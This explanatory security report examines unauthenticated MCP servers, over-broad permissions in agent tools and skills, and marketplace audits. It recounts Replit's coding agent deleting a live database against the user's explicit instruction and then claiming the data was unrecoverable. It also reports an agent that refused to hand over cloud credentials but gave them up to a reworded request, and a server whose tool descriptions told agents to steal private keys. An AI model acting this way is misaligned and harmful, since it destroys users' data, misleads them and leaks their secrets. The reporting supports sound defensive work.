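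Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. A new bucket was private, but its owner could open it to everyone by changing a setting (Amazon now blocks this by default). In March 2013 the security company Rapid7 guessed bucket names from lists of companies and websites. It found 12,328 buckets and could list the contents of 1,951, about one in six. Some of the listed files could still be private, because each file had its own permission. Many owners also wanted their files, such as website images, to be public. Rapid7 had to look through a sample of the files to learn that some held sales records, staff details and database backups.

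MongoDB's developers shipped a product that required no password, whereas S3 buckets became public because customers opened them. Anyone counting open agent services likewise has to determine who left each service open and whether anything behind it needed protection.

### What MCP has required since November 2024

None of MCP's five revisions requires a server to ask for a login. The first, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), left logins out of the core standard. Clients and servers could agree on their own method, and the maintainers wrote that they were considering ways to add one to the standard. The March 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added the OAuth procedure as an option for servers that clients reach over the web. The procedure applies only to developers who choose to have a login, and even they "should" rather than "must" follow it, although Zhou and colleagues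 describe it as mandatory.

Later revisions of the Model Context Protocol tightened the authorization procedure, but the July 2026 text still labels authorization as optional. Since June 2025, a server with a login must tell clients where to get a token and reject tokens meant for other services. The November 2025 changes include a way for clients to request further permissions as they need them. Since July 2026, a client must check which authorization server a response came from if the response names one, and it may not use credentials from one authorization server at another. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that OAuth systems had dealt with all these problems for years.

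What developers get by default matters more than the label. Padilla writes that the quickest way to create an MCP server produces one that answers anyone on the web. He compares this with Elasticsearch and Redis, two data stores that also first shipped without a login. TrendAI's *MCP Security*, a study from the security company Trend Micro, reports that many servers use the software library FastMCP, but very few have its login mechanism turned on. If both are right, open MCP servers resemble MongoDB more than S3. The fix was available from March 2025 at the latest, but developers had to add it themselves.

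### How researchers find open MCP servers

Zhou and colleagues first searched FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index machines on the internet instead of web pages. They looked for text that MCP servers typically send, such as the names of the protocol's messages, and excluded ordinary web pages. They found 28,715 candidates, each identified by an internet address and a port, the number that distinguishes one service from another on the same machine.

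They then sent every candidate the opening message of MCP's handshake, as described in Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025). In this handshake, the client gives its name, the features it supports and the MCP version it wants to use. The server replies with its own name, a version and the kinds of features it offers. Of the candidates, 7,973 (28%) gave a valid reply. Two of the researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server.

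After the handshake, a scanner can request the list of tools. If the server sends the list without asking for a token, researchers usually record the server as open and stop there, because calling a tool could change someone's data or run up a bill. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes a scan by the security company Knostic that stopped at this point. Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, did the same for *MCP Servers on the Internet*.

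A server that lists its tools may still refuse to run them. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* tested this by calling some tools, but none that write or delete data. About 70% of the exposed servers gave their full tool list to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when called, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. If those groups are nested, about three in five of the servers that list their tools also return real data, and about one in seven gives access to a sensitive system. Wiz does not say how many servers it tested, and they all belong to cloud environments it monitors, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. They are still the best available guide to how much a count based on tool lists overstates the danger.

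Scanners also record which version of MCP each server reports, but a server must reply with the version the client asks for if it supports that version. Censys found 89.4% of services reporting the March 2025 version. Wiz found nearly all reporting the original November 2024 version and concluded that they had never adopted the login procedure. The two scanners probably asked for different versions, in which case neither result shows how old the servers' software is.

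Future scans will need a different method. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removes the handshake and the session identifier, which was one of the strings that Zhou and colleagues searched for. It also requires every server to support a new "discover" request. A scanner that sends only the old opening message will miss servers that support only the new revision, so a lower count after July 2026 may not mean that security has improved.

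### Comparing five scans

| Researchers | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg (Knostic) | Mid-2025 | Searched Shodan, then checked a sample by hand | 1,862 servers found; all 119 checked listed their tools without a login |
| TrendAI | Mid-2025 | Looked for servers with neither a login nor encryption | 492 servers with 1,402 tools |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Scanned the internet and listed tools | 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses |
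| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Searched FOFA and Shodan, then sent the handshake | 7,973 live servers, 40.55% without a login |
| Padilla | 15–24 July 2026 | Searched eleven sources, sent the handshake and called tools | 414 servers tested, 91.8% without OAuth |

A server without OAuth may have another kind of login, so the last two rows don't necessarily show that the share of open servers more than doubled within months. Zhou and colleagues sorted their 7,973 servers into three groups: 3,233 (40.55%) had no login, 2,312 used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 used OAuth. Adding the servers with fixed keys to those with no login gives 5,545 servers without OAuth, or 69.5%. A fixed key is weaker than OAuth because it may never expire and does not show which user is calling, but it keeps out a stranger who doesn't have it.

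Padilla's own numbers contain the same gap. Of the 414 servers he tested, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. In his 21 July scan, he also found that 106 of 464 servers (22.8%) let anyone call their tools without a credential. He separates the two measures in his results but later calls the 91.8% the "rate of unauthenticated servers". Judging by the July scan, that is about four times too high.

The 91.8% is probably too high even as a measure of missing OAuth. Padilla left out servers that answered the handshake with a login error, as servers that enforce OAuth do, so his sample missed most of the well-protected ones. The same flaw is worse in Goldberg's result. Knostic searched for servers that responded to a handshake without a login, so it isn't surprising that none of the 119 it checked required one. Goldberg still concludes that all the servers Knostic found were insecure, including the 1,743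 that nobody had checked by hand.

TrendAI and Censys report only how many open servers they found, so a rate cannot be calculated from their results. TrendAI's total is small partly because it excludes open servers that encrypt their traffic. Censys notes that its scanner could not list the tools of a server with a properly working OAuth login, so its count of 12,520 services excludes such servers.

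The best estimate of the share of reachable MCP servers without a login is 40.55%, since only Zhou and colleagues published a full breakdown of servers with and without one. It covers servers that FOFA and Shodan had indexed, so it may omit servers on private networks or behind the delivery networks that many large companies place in front of their sites. Companies that use delivery networks probably also require logins more often, so the true share may be lower.

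A service that requires a login can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested. On 114 of them, anyone could register a new client program and choose the web address to which the server would send authorization codes. An attacker could register their own address, send a victim a sign-in link and, if the victim approved, receive a code that might give access to the victim's account. The researchers had selected servers that let programs register automatically, so their results are weak evidence about other OAuth servers. The attack also requires a victim to click and approve, which is unnecessary on a server without a login. It would be wrong to count these servers as unauthenticated, but a buyer shouldn't treat OAuth as proof of safety.

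### Copies, demonstrations and decoys

Many of the servers in these counts are copies. Zhou and colleagues treated servers as duplicates only if they shared the same address and port. When they later examined 1,118 OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387, or 35%, as duplicates of other deployments. Another 32 advertised OAuth but required no login. Zhou and colleagues did not publish a similar check of the 3,233 open servers, which could have far fewer separate operators.

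Censys found 177 services at a single address and 141 at another. A family of 319 services, each named after a local area in the United States, had identical tools. In all, 42.6% of the services had exactly the same tools as at least one other, and 9.1% completed the handshake but offered nothing. The total also depended on how long the scanner had been running. Censys started scanning on 24 April 2026, had found 12,520 services four days later and passed 21,000 by 6 May. Deployments can hardly have grown by two-thirds in eight days, so most of the increase probably came from the scanner finding services that were already running.

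Other servers appeared to be decoys, tests or demonstrations. One, named "prod-corp-mcp-server", offered the configuration of a production database and what looked like many API keys across 18 machines. None of the data appeared genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was most likely a decoy to attract and observe attackers, or a test. Another, named "Complete-Malicious-MCP-Server", had tools whose descriptions contained instructions for an agent to steal the user's private keys. Censys thought it was a demonstration of what a malicious server could look like.

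A tool with a dangerous name also may not do what the name suggests. Censys found about 90 services with tools called "run_command", "execute_command" or something similar, which would let a stranger operate the machine if they worked, but it didn't try them. Using a broader definition, it put 687 services in a category for system control. Padilla also reports 687, but he counted individual tools that run commands, on 640 servers. The match appears to be a coincidence, and the two figures don't confirm each other because one counts services and the other counts tools.

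Short-lived servers affect the total count more than the count of dangerous servers. Three days after Padilla's scan of 21 July, 41.6% of the servers he had found were gone, but only 9 of the 41 he had rated critical (22%) had disappeared. He describes critical servers as ones that let anyone run commands. They seem to last longer than average, perhaps because people depend on them for real work. A single scan therefore picks up many short-lived experiments, along with a smaller group of servers that an attacker could still find the following week.

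### Servers that exposed real data

Zhou and colleagues also checked a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, which was meant for internal use but had no login. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported it, and it now has a public vulnerability number, CVE-2025-61510. They don't say how many servers they checked, so a rate can't be calculated from this one case.

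Wiz found more such cases, some of them at Fortune 500 companies. One server returned a named person's retirement account balance to an anonymous caller. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker that contained security cases and hardcoded credentials. In many of these cases, the system behind the MCP server required a login, but the MCP server used its own stored credential to log in for every caller, including anonymous ones.

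Some servers that should require a login instead let a language model with access to the machine decide which requests to carry out. When Wiz's researchers asked one such agent for the company's Amazon credentials, it refused, but it returned them when asked to validate its access role by retrieving the same information. A login would have stopped both requests regardless of how they were worded.

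These servers were open for the same reason as the MongoDB databases, and the fix was just as well known. They are strong evidence that the mistake has recurred in agent software. They don't show how common it is among servers that hold anything valuable, where the rate could be much lower than 40.55%.

### OpenClaw's control panels and the latest totals

OpenClaw usually runs on its owner's computer, and the owner manages it through a control panel in a web browser. By default, the panel accepts connections only from that computer. The project's instructions recommend an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere, but thousands of owners put the panel directly on the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 of these exposed panels on 31 January 2026. Less than a week earlier, there were about 1,000.

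Censys identified the 21,639 exposed panels by the title of the web page, which a visitor can see before logging in. Most of them still required a token before anyone could view or use the agent, and Censys gives no number for those that did not. The owners had changed the default, as S3's customers did, but generally left the login in place. Exposure still carries some risk, because an attacker can try to guess the token or use a flaw in the login page. But it would be wrong to add these panels to the count of 3,233 MCP servers that had no login.

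The latest totals, for July 2026, come from Censys, which found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI-related products, up from about 164,000 in October 2025 (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). By then, more than 54,000 OpenClaw control panels were online. If the total includes them, OpenClaw accounts for about half of the increase, since it had almost no exposed panels before late January.

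The largest group was nearly 114,000 installations of n8n, a program for automating tasks that can connect agents to other services. Roughly 77,000 of these ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical vulnerability. This is more worrying than exposure alone, but it concerns missing updates rather than missing logins. Sabin adds that the findings do not establish whether attackers could exploit the systems. The total of 268,000 also does not separate systems that require a login from those that don't, so it measures how much AI software people are putting online and only loosely indicates how much of it can be used without a login.

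### Signs of attackers

Someone is looking for open MCP servers. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no agent software. The host had received correctly formatted MCP handshakes from 49 addresses. It had also received requests, possibly from the same visitors, for files in which coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor store settings and passwords. The handshakes and file requests were part of a group of only about 200 requests, far fewer than those aimed at older kinds of web software.

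The handshakes alone do not identify their senders. Some may have come from researchers, since a scanner like the one Censys runs opens with the same message. A single operator can use many addresses, so the 49 addresses may belong to fewer than 49 groups. The requests for password files are harder to explain as research, because a scanner built only to count MCP servers does not need them. The host was an ordinary website and, unlike a decoy, did not answer the handshake, so the logs cannot show what the visitors would have done after a reply.

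None of the scans documented an intrusion by anyone other than the researchers, but one could go unnoticed. The MongoDB attackers left ransom notes, whereas a thief who copies records through an MCP server leaves little trace. As Wiz explains, the server makes its usual request with its usual credential, so the system behind it detects nothing wrong. There are no failed logins to trigger an alarm. The evidence therefore shows vulnerability in MCP servers, with real records accessible to strangers, while exploitation remains likely but undocumented.

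The operator of a single server can get a clearer answer than any of these scans provide. From a computer outside the company's network and without credentials, they can send the handshake (or the new "discover" request), ask for the list of tools and call one that only reads data. If the server refuses the call, its login works where it matters most, though the operator should repeat the test for every tool that handles private data or makes changes. If the call succeeds, the operator has to decide whether everyone should be able to see the result. They also need to check what the server's stored credential allows, because a stranger can use whatever the server's tools can reach with it.

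## Measuring permissions beyond what the task needs

A login keeps strangers out, while permissions limit what an agent can do once it is in and what a thief can do with its token. To check whether those permissions are too broad, a reviewer can list everything a program is allowed to do and cross off what it actually does, which leaves the excess permissions.

Suppose a mail assistant has a token that lets it read messages, send them, delete them and change the account's settings. Its owner uses it only to summarize the morning's mail:

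{read, send, delete, change settings} − {read} = {send, delete, change settings}

The task doesn't need three of the four permissions, but this count doesn't measure how much damage each could do. The owner may be able to recover a deleted message from the trash, whereas a changed setting could forward all future mail to a stranger.

A permission that a task uses can also be broader than the task needs. A morning email summary needs only that day's messages, but "read" permission often covers the whole mailbox, including years of bank letters. Counting unused permissions does not measure this excess or how long access lasts. A token issued for a one-minute task may work for months.

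The subtraction also misses permissions that an app uses but doesn't need, so it is better at finding careless developers than dishonest ones. For example, it would have found no excess in the Android flashlight app that passed users' locations to advertisers, because the app used its location permission.

### Android apps in 2010

In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) compared the permissions requested by 940 apps with those the apps needed. Most of the apps were among the most popular in Android Market in October 2010. The requested permissions were easy to find because each app declared them before installation. To identify the needed permissions, the researchers had to know which permission each of the phone's functions required, but Android's documentation gave this for only 78 functions. They modified Android to log every permission check, ran automated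 tests that called as many functions as possible, and found 1,259 that required a permission. Their tool, Stowaway, then searched each app's code for calls to these functions and compared the permissions they required with those the app had requested.

The researchers checked 40 of the apps by hand. Stowaway had flagged 18 of them, and 17 of those did have unnecessary permissions. Of the other 900 apps, Stowaway could trace every relevant call in 795. It flagged 32.7% of these, or about 30% after correcting for the error rate in the hand-checked sample. The true share may be higher, because Stowaway counted a permission as used even if the code that needed it never ran.

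Of the flagged apps, 56% requested one unnecessary permission and 94% requested four or fewer. Many developers seem to have misunderstood when an app needs a permission. For example, an app can open the phone's own camera app to take a photo, and then only the camera app needs the camera permission. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the camera app in this way. Some developers may also have requested extra permissions deliberately, because Android did not automatically install updates that requested new ones.

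The mistake did not disappear as Android matured. Among popular apps, the share with excess permissions grew over the platform's first years.

### Smart-home apps and bundled permissions

SmartThings is Samsung's platform for controlling locks, lights and alarms through small apps, which then ran in Samsung's cloud. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016) examined the source code of 499 of these apps. They found that developers could not have avoided many of the excess permissions, because those came from the platform's design.

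SmartThings grouped permissions into bundles called capabilities. The lock capability included commands to lock and unlock a door, so an app that only locked the door automatically could also unlock it. The researchers compared the commands and device readings in each app's requested capabilities with those the app used. At least 276 apps (55%) had access to commands or readings they didn't use.

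SmartThings also gave apps unneeded permissions at installation. When a user chose a device for an app, the app received every capability of that device. An app that had asked only for a lock's battery level could therefore open the lock and change its codes. The researchers found 213 apps (43%) that had gained capabilities this way and didn't use them. They could not know which devices each household owned, so they assumed the ones with the fewest capabilities, which makes 213 a minimum.

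To demonstrate the danger, the researchers wrote a battery monitor that sent a lock's codes to an attacker by text message. They also surveyed 22 SmartThings users. More than 70% were interested in a battery monitor and would have given it access to a door lock, but only 14% realized it could spy on the codes.

Fernandes and colleagues counted single commands inside a permission to get the 55% for SmartThings, whereas Felt and colleagues counted whole permissions to get the 30% for Android. An Android app that had internet access and contacted only one website would have had no excess in the Android study, though it could have contacted any site. Because researchers find more excess when they count smaller units, the higher SmartThings figure does not show that smart-home developers were more careless.

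Removing excess permissions can also break apps. Of the 499 SmartThings apps, 68 used capabilities that they had never requested. One slowly brightened the bedroom lights to wake people up, and changed the lights' color if the bulbs allowed it. Apps like this would have lost features if Samsung had narrowed the permissions, and the researchers warned that correcting the problem would become harder as the number of apps grew.

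### One role at Capital One

In the cloud, permissions often belong to a machine instead of a person. Amazon's customers give a server a role, which is a set of permissions, and the server gets temporary credentials for that role from an internal address called the metadata service. Capital One, an American bank, gave such a role to a web application firewall, a program that filters traffic to a website.

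In March 2019 a former Amazon engineer found that the configuration of Capital One's firewall let outside commands reach the server behind it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) describes the three commands that followed. The first obtained the credentials of the firewall's role. The second used them to list the company's more than 700 storage buckets. The third copied files from the buckets the role had permission to read.

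Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) identifies the first step as server-side request forgery, a well-known way of tricking a server into making a request for an outsider. This gave the intruder credentials for a role that could list and read the files in any bucket. The role belonged to a program that filters web traffic, which has no obvious need to read credit card applications. With a narrower role, the same trick would have given access to very little. Instead, the intruder obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, including roughly 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers.

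Capital One's own logs contained evidence that the firewall's role had more permissions than it needed. According to the complaint, the role did not list buckets in the ordinary course of business. Comparing its permissions with its past activity could have revealed that it had a permission it never used. Capital One learned of the theft only on 17 July, almost four months after the first files were copied, when a stranger emailed to say that its data seemed to be on GitHub.

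Amazon and its critics disagreed about who was at fault. In a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, Amazon's cloud security chief, Stephen Schmidt, blamed the firewall's configuration and permissions that were "likely broader than intended", both set by Capital One. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden replied that Google had built in protection against this kind of forgery in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, while Amazon had not. The bank's regulator, the OCC (2020), fined Capital One $80 million for moving to the cloud without an effective risk assessment and then failing to correct the deficiencies in time.

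Amazon could have made the credentials harder to steal, and Capital One could have made them less useful to a thief. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes the same method being used to take role credentials from the misconfigured servers of several Amazon customers, not just Capital One.

### Why an agent's needs are harder to list

The code of an Android app determines which functions it can call before anyone installs it, whereas an agent's model chooses its actions while it works, based on the request and what it has read. Filing an invoice takes a few predictable steps. But if a bookkeeper types "sort out the problem with this supplier", the agent may have to search old bills, write an email, issue a credit note or make a payment, so nobody can derive a complete list of permissions from that request.

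A reviewer can use the agent's logs instead, as with Capital One's firewall. But one month of logs leaves out tasks the agent does only at the end of the year, so some permissions that look excessive may be necessary. The logs also include anything the agent did without good reason. Felt and colleagues avoided the first problem by analyzing apps' code, which contains rare actions as well as common ones.

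The list of granted permissions is also harder to compile. An accounting server might offer the agent only a "find supplier" tool while its stored token also allows payments. Someone who steals the token could then make payments, even though the agent cannot do so through that server. A reviewer who looked only at the tools would miss this excess permission.

The token's scope may also be wider than the task needs. MCP lets a server request particular scopes, but the service behind the server defines which scopes exist. If an accounting service offers only full access, the developer of the MCP server cannot request less, just as SmartThings developers could not request permission to lock a door without also getting permission to unlock it. Many API keys also give access to a whole account.

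Local MCP servers usually have no separate grant of permissions, so they can open any file their user can. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) identify this lack of least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) as one root cause of attacks that mislead agents with planted text.

### What 2,562 MCP applications use

For *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) downloaded the source code of 2,562 applications listed on the marketplace MCP Market. Their program searched it for calls to functions that use the network, file system, memory or operating system (for example, to start another program).

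| Resource | Servers whose code uses it | Share of 2,562 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| Operating system | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that MCP applications often run with excessive privileges. These numbers cover only what the servers use, so they don't establish that conclusion, though it may be true. A weather server, for example, is counted in the first row for contacting a weather service, which it has to do. To find the excess, the researchers would also have had to establish what each server was allowed to do and what it needed for its purpose.

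They also report that less popular servers contain more dangerous calls, since those with ten GitHub stars or fewer account for 1,837 of them. But the totals for all the popularity groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications, so they must be counts of servers, not calls. The 1,837 shows only that most servers have few stars. Popular servers are in fact more likely to contain these calls. Operating-system functions are used by 45% of the servers with ten stars or fewer, compared with 53 of the 57 (93%) that have more than 1,000 stars. For file functions, the shares are 20% and 67%. These differences don't show that popular servers are more dangerous, because popular projects are probably larger programs that do more, but they do contradict the advice a buyer might take from the paper, which is to choose popular servers.

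Searching code for risky functions also has limits. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested a scanner that works this way on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. It detected both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, a language it could not analyze. The researchers detected all nine by running them in an isolated environment and observing their behavior. However, five very different servers received the same risk score, including one whose only planted fault was outdated components. The tests included no harmless servers, so they do not show how often the scanner would raise a false alarm.

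### File access beyond a tool's stated purpose

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring excess in *My Credentials, Please*. They collected 21,097 listings from nine registries and managed to start and classify 4,806 servers that run on the user's own computer. A language model read the descriptions of each server's tools, sorted the server into one or more of twelve categories and noted whether it handled files. Of the 4,806 servers, 787 (16.4%) handled files but were not in the file category.

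Huang and colleagues treat the 787 MCP servers (16.4%) only as a first filter and warn against concluding that one in six has file access it should not have. A server that keeps track of a user's preferences, for example, has to save them somewhere even though it is not a file server. Nobody has checked the language model's classifications against reliable labels. The 16.4% is also a poor measure of what servers can do, because nearly any local server can open the user's files, even if its tools never mention them.

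The study's second part tested individual tools. For each one, a language model drafted a boundary for the files that the tool should need, based on its description, its inputs and the way the user starts the server. The researchers planted a file with fake credentials outside that boundary and then called the tool three times:

1. They asked for the planted file with no restrictions on the server. The test succeeded if the fake credentials came back.
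2. They made an ordinary request while the operating system confined the server to the boundary. The tool had to keep working.
3. They repeated the first request with the server still confined. This time the credentials had to stay hidden.

The researchers confirmed 150 cases. In 136, the exact planted text came back, and in the other 14 they relied on different evidence, such as a file the tool had written.

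One of the tools they tested belonged to Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The tool, "git_add", adds a file to the next version of a project. It accepted files from outside the project, and a second tool would then display their contents. A misled agent could therefore use two harmless-looking tools to reveal the private key its owner uses to log in to other machines. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2026-27735.

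The 150 cases are much stronger evidence than the 787 servers, but they do not show how common the problem is. Each case is a tool, one server may have several, and the researchers tested only candidates that already looked vulnerable. A language model estimated the boundaries, and nobody has measured how accurate those estimates are. If a boundary was too narrow, legitimate access would count as a violation. The tests also began with the harmful call, so they do not show how easily an attacker could get an agent to make it.

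The researchers also write that confining the servers reliably stopped the leaks without disrupting normal work. Their definition guaranteed that result, because they counted a tool as a confirmed case only if it passed all three tests. The 150 cases therefore exclude any tool that broke or still leaked when confined.

Excess file access by local MCP servers meets the conditions for a recurrence, and showing this doesn't require a percentage. Android confined each app to its own files by default more than a decade before MCP appeared. MCP leaves this protection to the host and to each server's developer, and in typical installations neither provides it.

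### OAuth permissions in skills

The highest figure for agents comes from Lakera, a company that sells security for AI systems. It collected 4,310 skills for the agent OpenClaw and analyzed 221 of them in depth. It reports that 70.1% of those 221 requested broader OAuth scopes than they needed. Some requested full access to a user's code repositories when read access would have been enough.

Buyers need this kind of comparison between what a skill requests and what its job requires. But Lakera does not explain how it chose the 221 skills or decided what each one required. Its description of the problem also includes skills storing or reusing tokens, which is a different fault from having too broad a scope.

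The 70.1% figure is good evidence that the mistake occurs in skills, but not that seven in ten skills in the marketplace make it, because the rate depends heavily on which skills Lakera chose. The figure represents about 155 of the 221 skills. If Lakera selected the 221 because they looked risky and the remaining skills had no such problem, the rate for all 4,310 would be only 3.6%. At least 155 of the 221 must have used OAuth in some way, which seems high for a marketplace where fewer than half of the skills contain a script, so Lakera may have concentrated on skills that connect to accounts.

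None of these studies compared what agents did in real work with what their tokens allowed, but the owner of a single agent can. The owner should take the granted permissions from the settings page of each connected account, which usually shows them, because the agent's list of tools can omit some. A month or more of logs shows which permissions the agent used. For each unused permission, the owner should try to name a task that will need it and, if there is none, remove it on a test account to see whether anything breaks. Requiring the user to approve each action does not reduce the token's permissions, so anyone who steals it can still use them all.

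### The stolen Drift tokens

Examining each incident reveals details that a count of permissions leaves out, such as whose token was involved, what it allowed, how long it lasted and what stopped it.

Drift is a chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections. According to Salesloft, an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August the intruder used them to copy records from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations might be affected.

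The tokens gave access to the customers' data, but the customers could not control how Drift stored the tokens. A website chat agent has to look up visitors and record new contacts, but it probably does not need to export support cases in bulk. Those cases were especially valuable to the attackers because people had pasted passwords and keys into them. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its API tokens in the copied text and replaced them.

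The intruder's access did not expire during the ten days of copying and ended only when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token on 20 August. The security company Okta was already protected because it had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. The intruder had a valid token for Okta's account but tried to use it from an address that was not approved.

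A similar limit helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Token Security's *AI Agents on the Loose* (2026), the agents obtained working Amazon keys that did not let them change anything in Hugging Face's cloud, and a database rejected their credentials because they came from an unapproved source.

### An employee's token at Context.ai

Vercel hosts websites, and its customers store passwords and keys in settings called environment variables. In April 2026 Vercel disclosed an intrusion that had started at Context.ai, which made an AI office assistant. A Vercel employee had signed up for the assistant with a work Google account and, Context.ai said, had granted it every permission it asked for.

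Context.ai discovered and stopped a break-in to its systems in March, but did not learn until April that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. The intruder used one of those tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google account, and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables.

One person's decision to try an assistant had put other companies' keys at risk. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so a review of its official suppliers would have missed the connection. Vercel could have found it in the list of outside programs that employees had connected to their Google accounts, and its administrators could have blocked programs that asked for such broad access. The token also stayed valid after the break-in, because a company has no reason to revoke a token it doesn't know was stolen.

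Vercel limited the loss by storing variables that customers had marked as sensitive in a form that nobody could read back. The intruder read variables that customers had not marked, and the company said it had no evidence that the intruder had obtained any of the marked ones.

### A live database at Replit

Excess permission can also do damage when nobody steals anything. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

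Replit's platform had given the agent the access it used for the project. A coding agent needs to create and delete data while it tests an application, but it can do this in a copy of the database. Lemkin's project used one database for both testing and live records, so the permission the agent needed for its tests also covered the real data. Lemkin's instruction not to change anything was only text for the model to read and did not remove any of the agent's permissions.

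Nothing stopped the agent from deleting the data, and it then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. He restored it by returning the project to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, as software teams had done for decades before coding agents existed.

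## Auditing a marketplace for malicious add-ons

Add-ons can use an agent's access, so anyone who relies on a marketplace needs to know how many of its add-ons are malicious. For agent skills, estimates from published audits range from 0.16% to about 12%, and some scanners flag nearly half of a marketplace. Earlier app stores provide a baseline for judging these numbers.

### Malicious apps on Android in 2011

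*Hey, You, Get Off of My Market* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2012) describes an audit of 204,040 free apps collected in May and June 2011 from the official Android Market and four alternative markets. For each of ten known malware families, the researchers' program, DroidRanger, picked out apps with the permissions that family needed and searched their code for the family's typical behavior, such as texting particular premium-rate numbers. To find unknown malware, it picked out apps that downloaded extra code from a website or kept code in an unusual folder. The researchers ran these apps, recorded what they did and examined the suspicious ones by hand.

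The researchers found 211 malicious apps. The official market had 32 among its 153,002 apps (0.02%), and the rates in alternative markets ranged from 0.20% to 0.47%. Some apps appeared in several markets, and counting each only once gives 148 malicious apps out of 182,823, or 0.08%. The true number was probably higher, because DroidRanger looked for only two signs of unknown malware. In August 2011, the researchers tested a leading antivirus app on 119 of the malicious apps, and it missed 28.

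A count taken at one moment reflects both how much malware gets into a store and how fast the store deletes it, so Google's lower rate doesn't show that it kept malware out. According to Zhou and colleagues, neither the official nor the alternative markets had a rigorous vetting process at the time, but Google removed malware promptly once someone found it. Google had removed DroidDream from the official market by the time of the audit, yet the researchers still found it in alternative markets. Malware can also harm many users even when a store's rate is low. DroidDream infected more than 260,000 users in the 48 hours before Google removed it.

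### Rule-breaking voice apps that Amazon approved

Submitting apps that break a store's rules tests how well its reviewers stop a determined attacker, which counting the malicious apps already in the store can't show. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues spent 15 months submitting voice apps for Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant that deliberately broke the companies' content and privacy rules. (Amazon calls its voice apps skills, but they are unrelated to agent skills.) Amazon certified all 234 apps submitted to it, although some needed a second submission, according to the researchers' site, VPA Sec Lab. Google certified 148 of 381, or 39%. The researchers removed the offending content after each approval so that the public would not encounter it.

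A voice app's code ran on its developer's own server, so reviewers could talk to the app but not read its code, and the developer could change the code after approval. Amazon told the researchers that it had since added further checks.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 755 children's skills already in Amazon's store, and 31 of them (4%) broke its rules. A voice app that asks a child a forbidden question breaks a rule without being malware, so this rate cannot be compared with DroidRanger's 0.02%. The 100% pass rate is the result that applies to agent skills. It shows that a store can have a review process, and tell its users so, while stopping almost nothing.

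### How an audit gets from 98,380 skills to 157

An audit collects the add-ons, removes duplicates, scans what is left, checks whether the alarms are real and reports the result as a share of a stated total. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest example for agent skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they copied 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills stored on GitHub.

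An audit's result depends partly on which skills it includes. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues surveyed the same two sites in December 2025 and left out 7,353 entries (17.3%) because their repositories no longer existed. Malicious skills may be overrepresented among those entries, since people delete them once someone notices. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which researchers at the security company Snyk counted every skill that OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, had ever hosted. Including deleted skills better shows what attackers have tried, while leaving them out is closer to what a user could install today.

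Duplicates are easy to remove if the files are identical, but if an attacker changes the name and a few words, a file comparison will treat the copy as a new skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted it again if someone republished it under a new name or account, which they saw attackers do.

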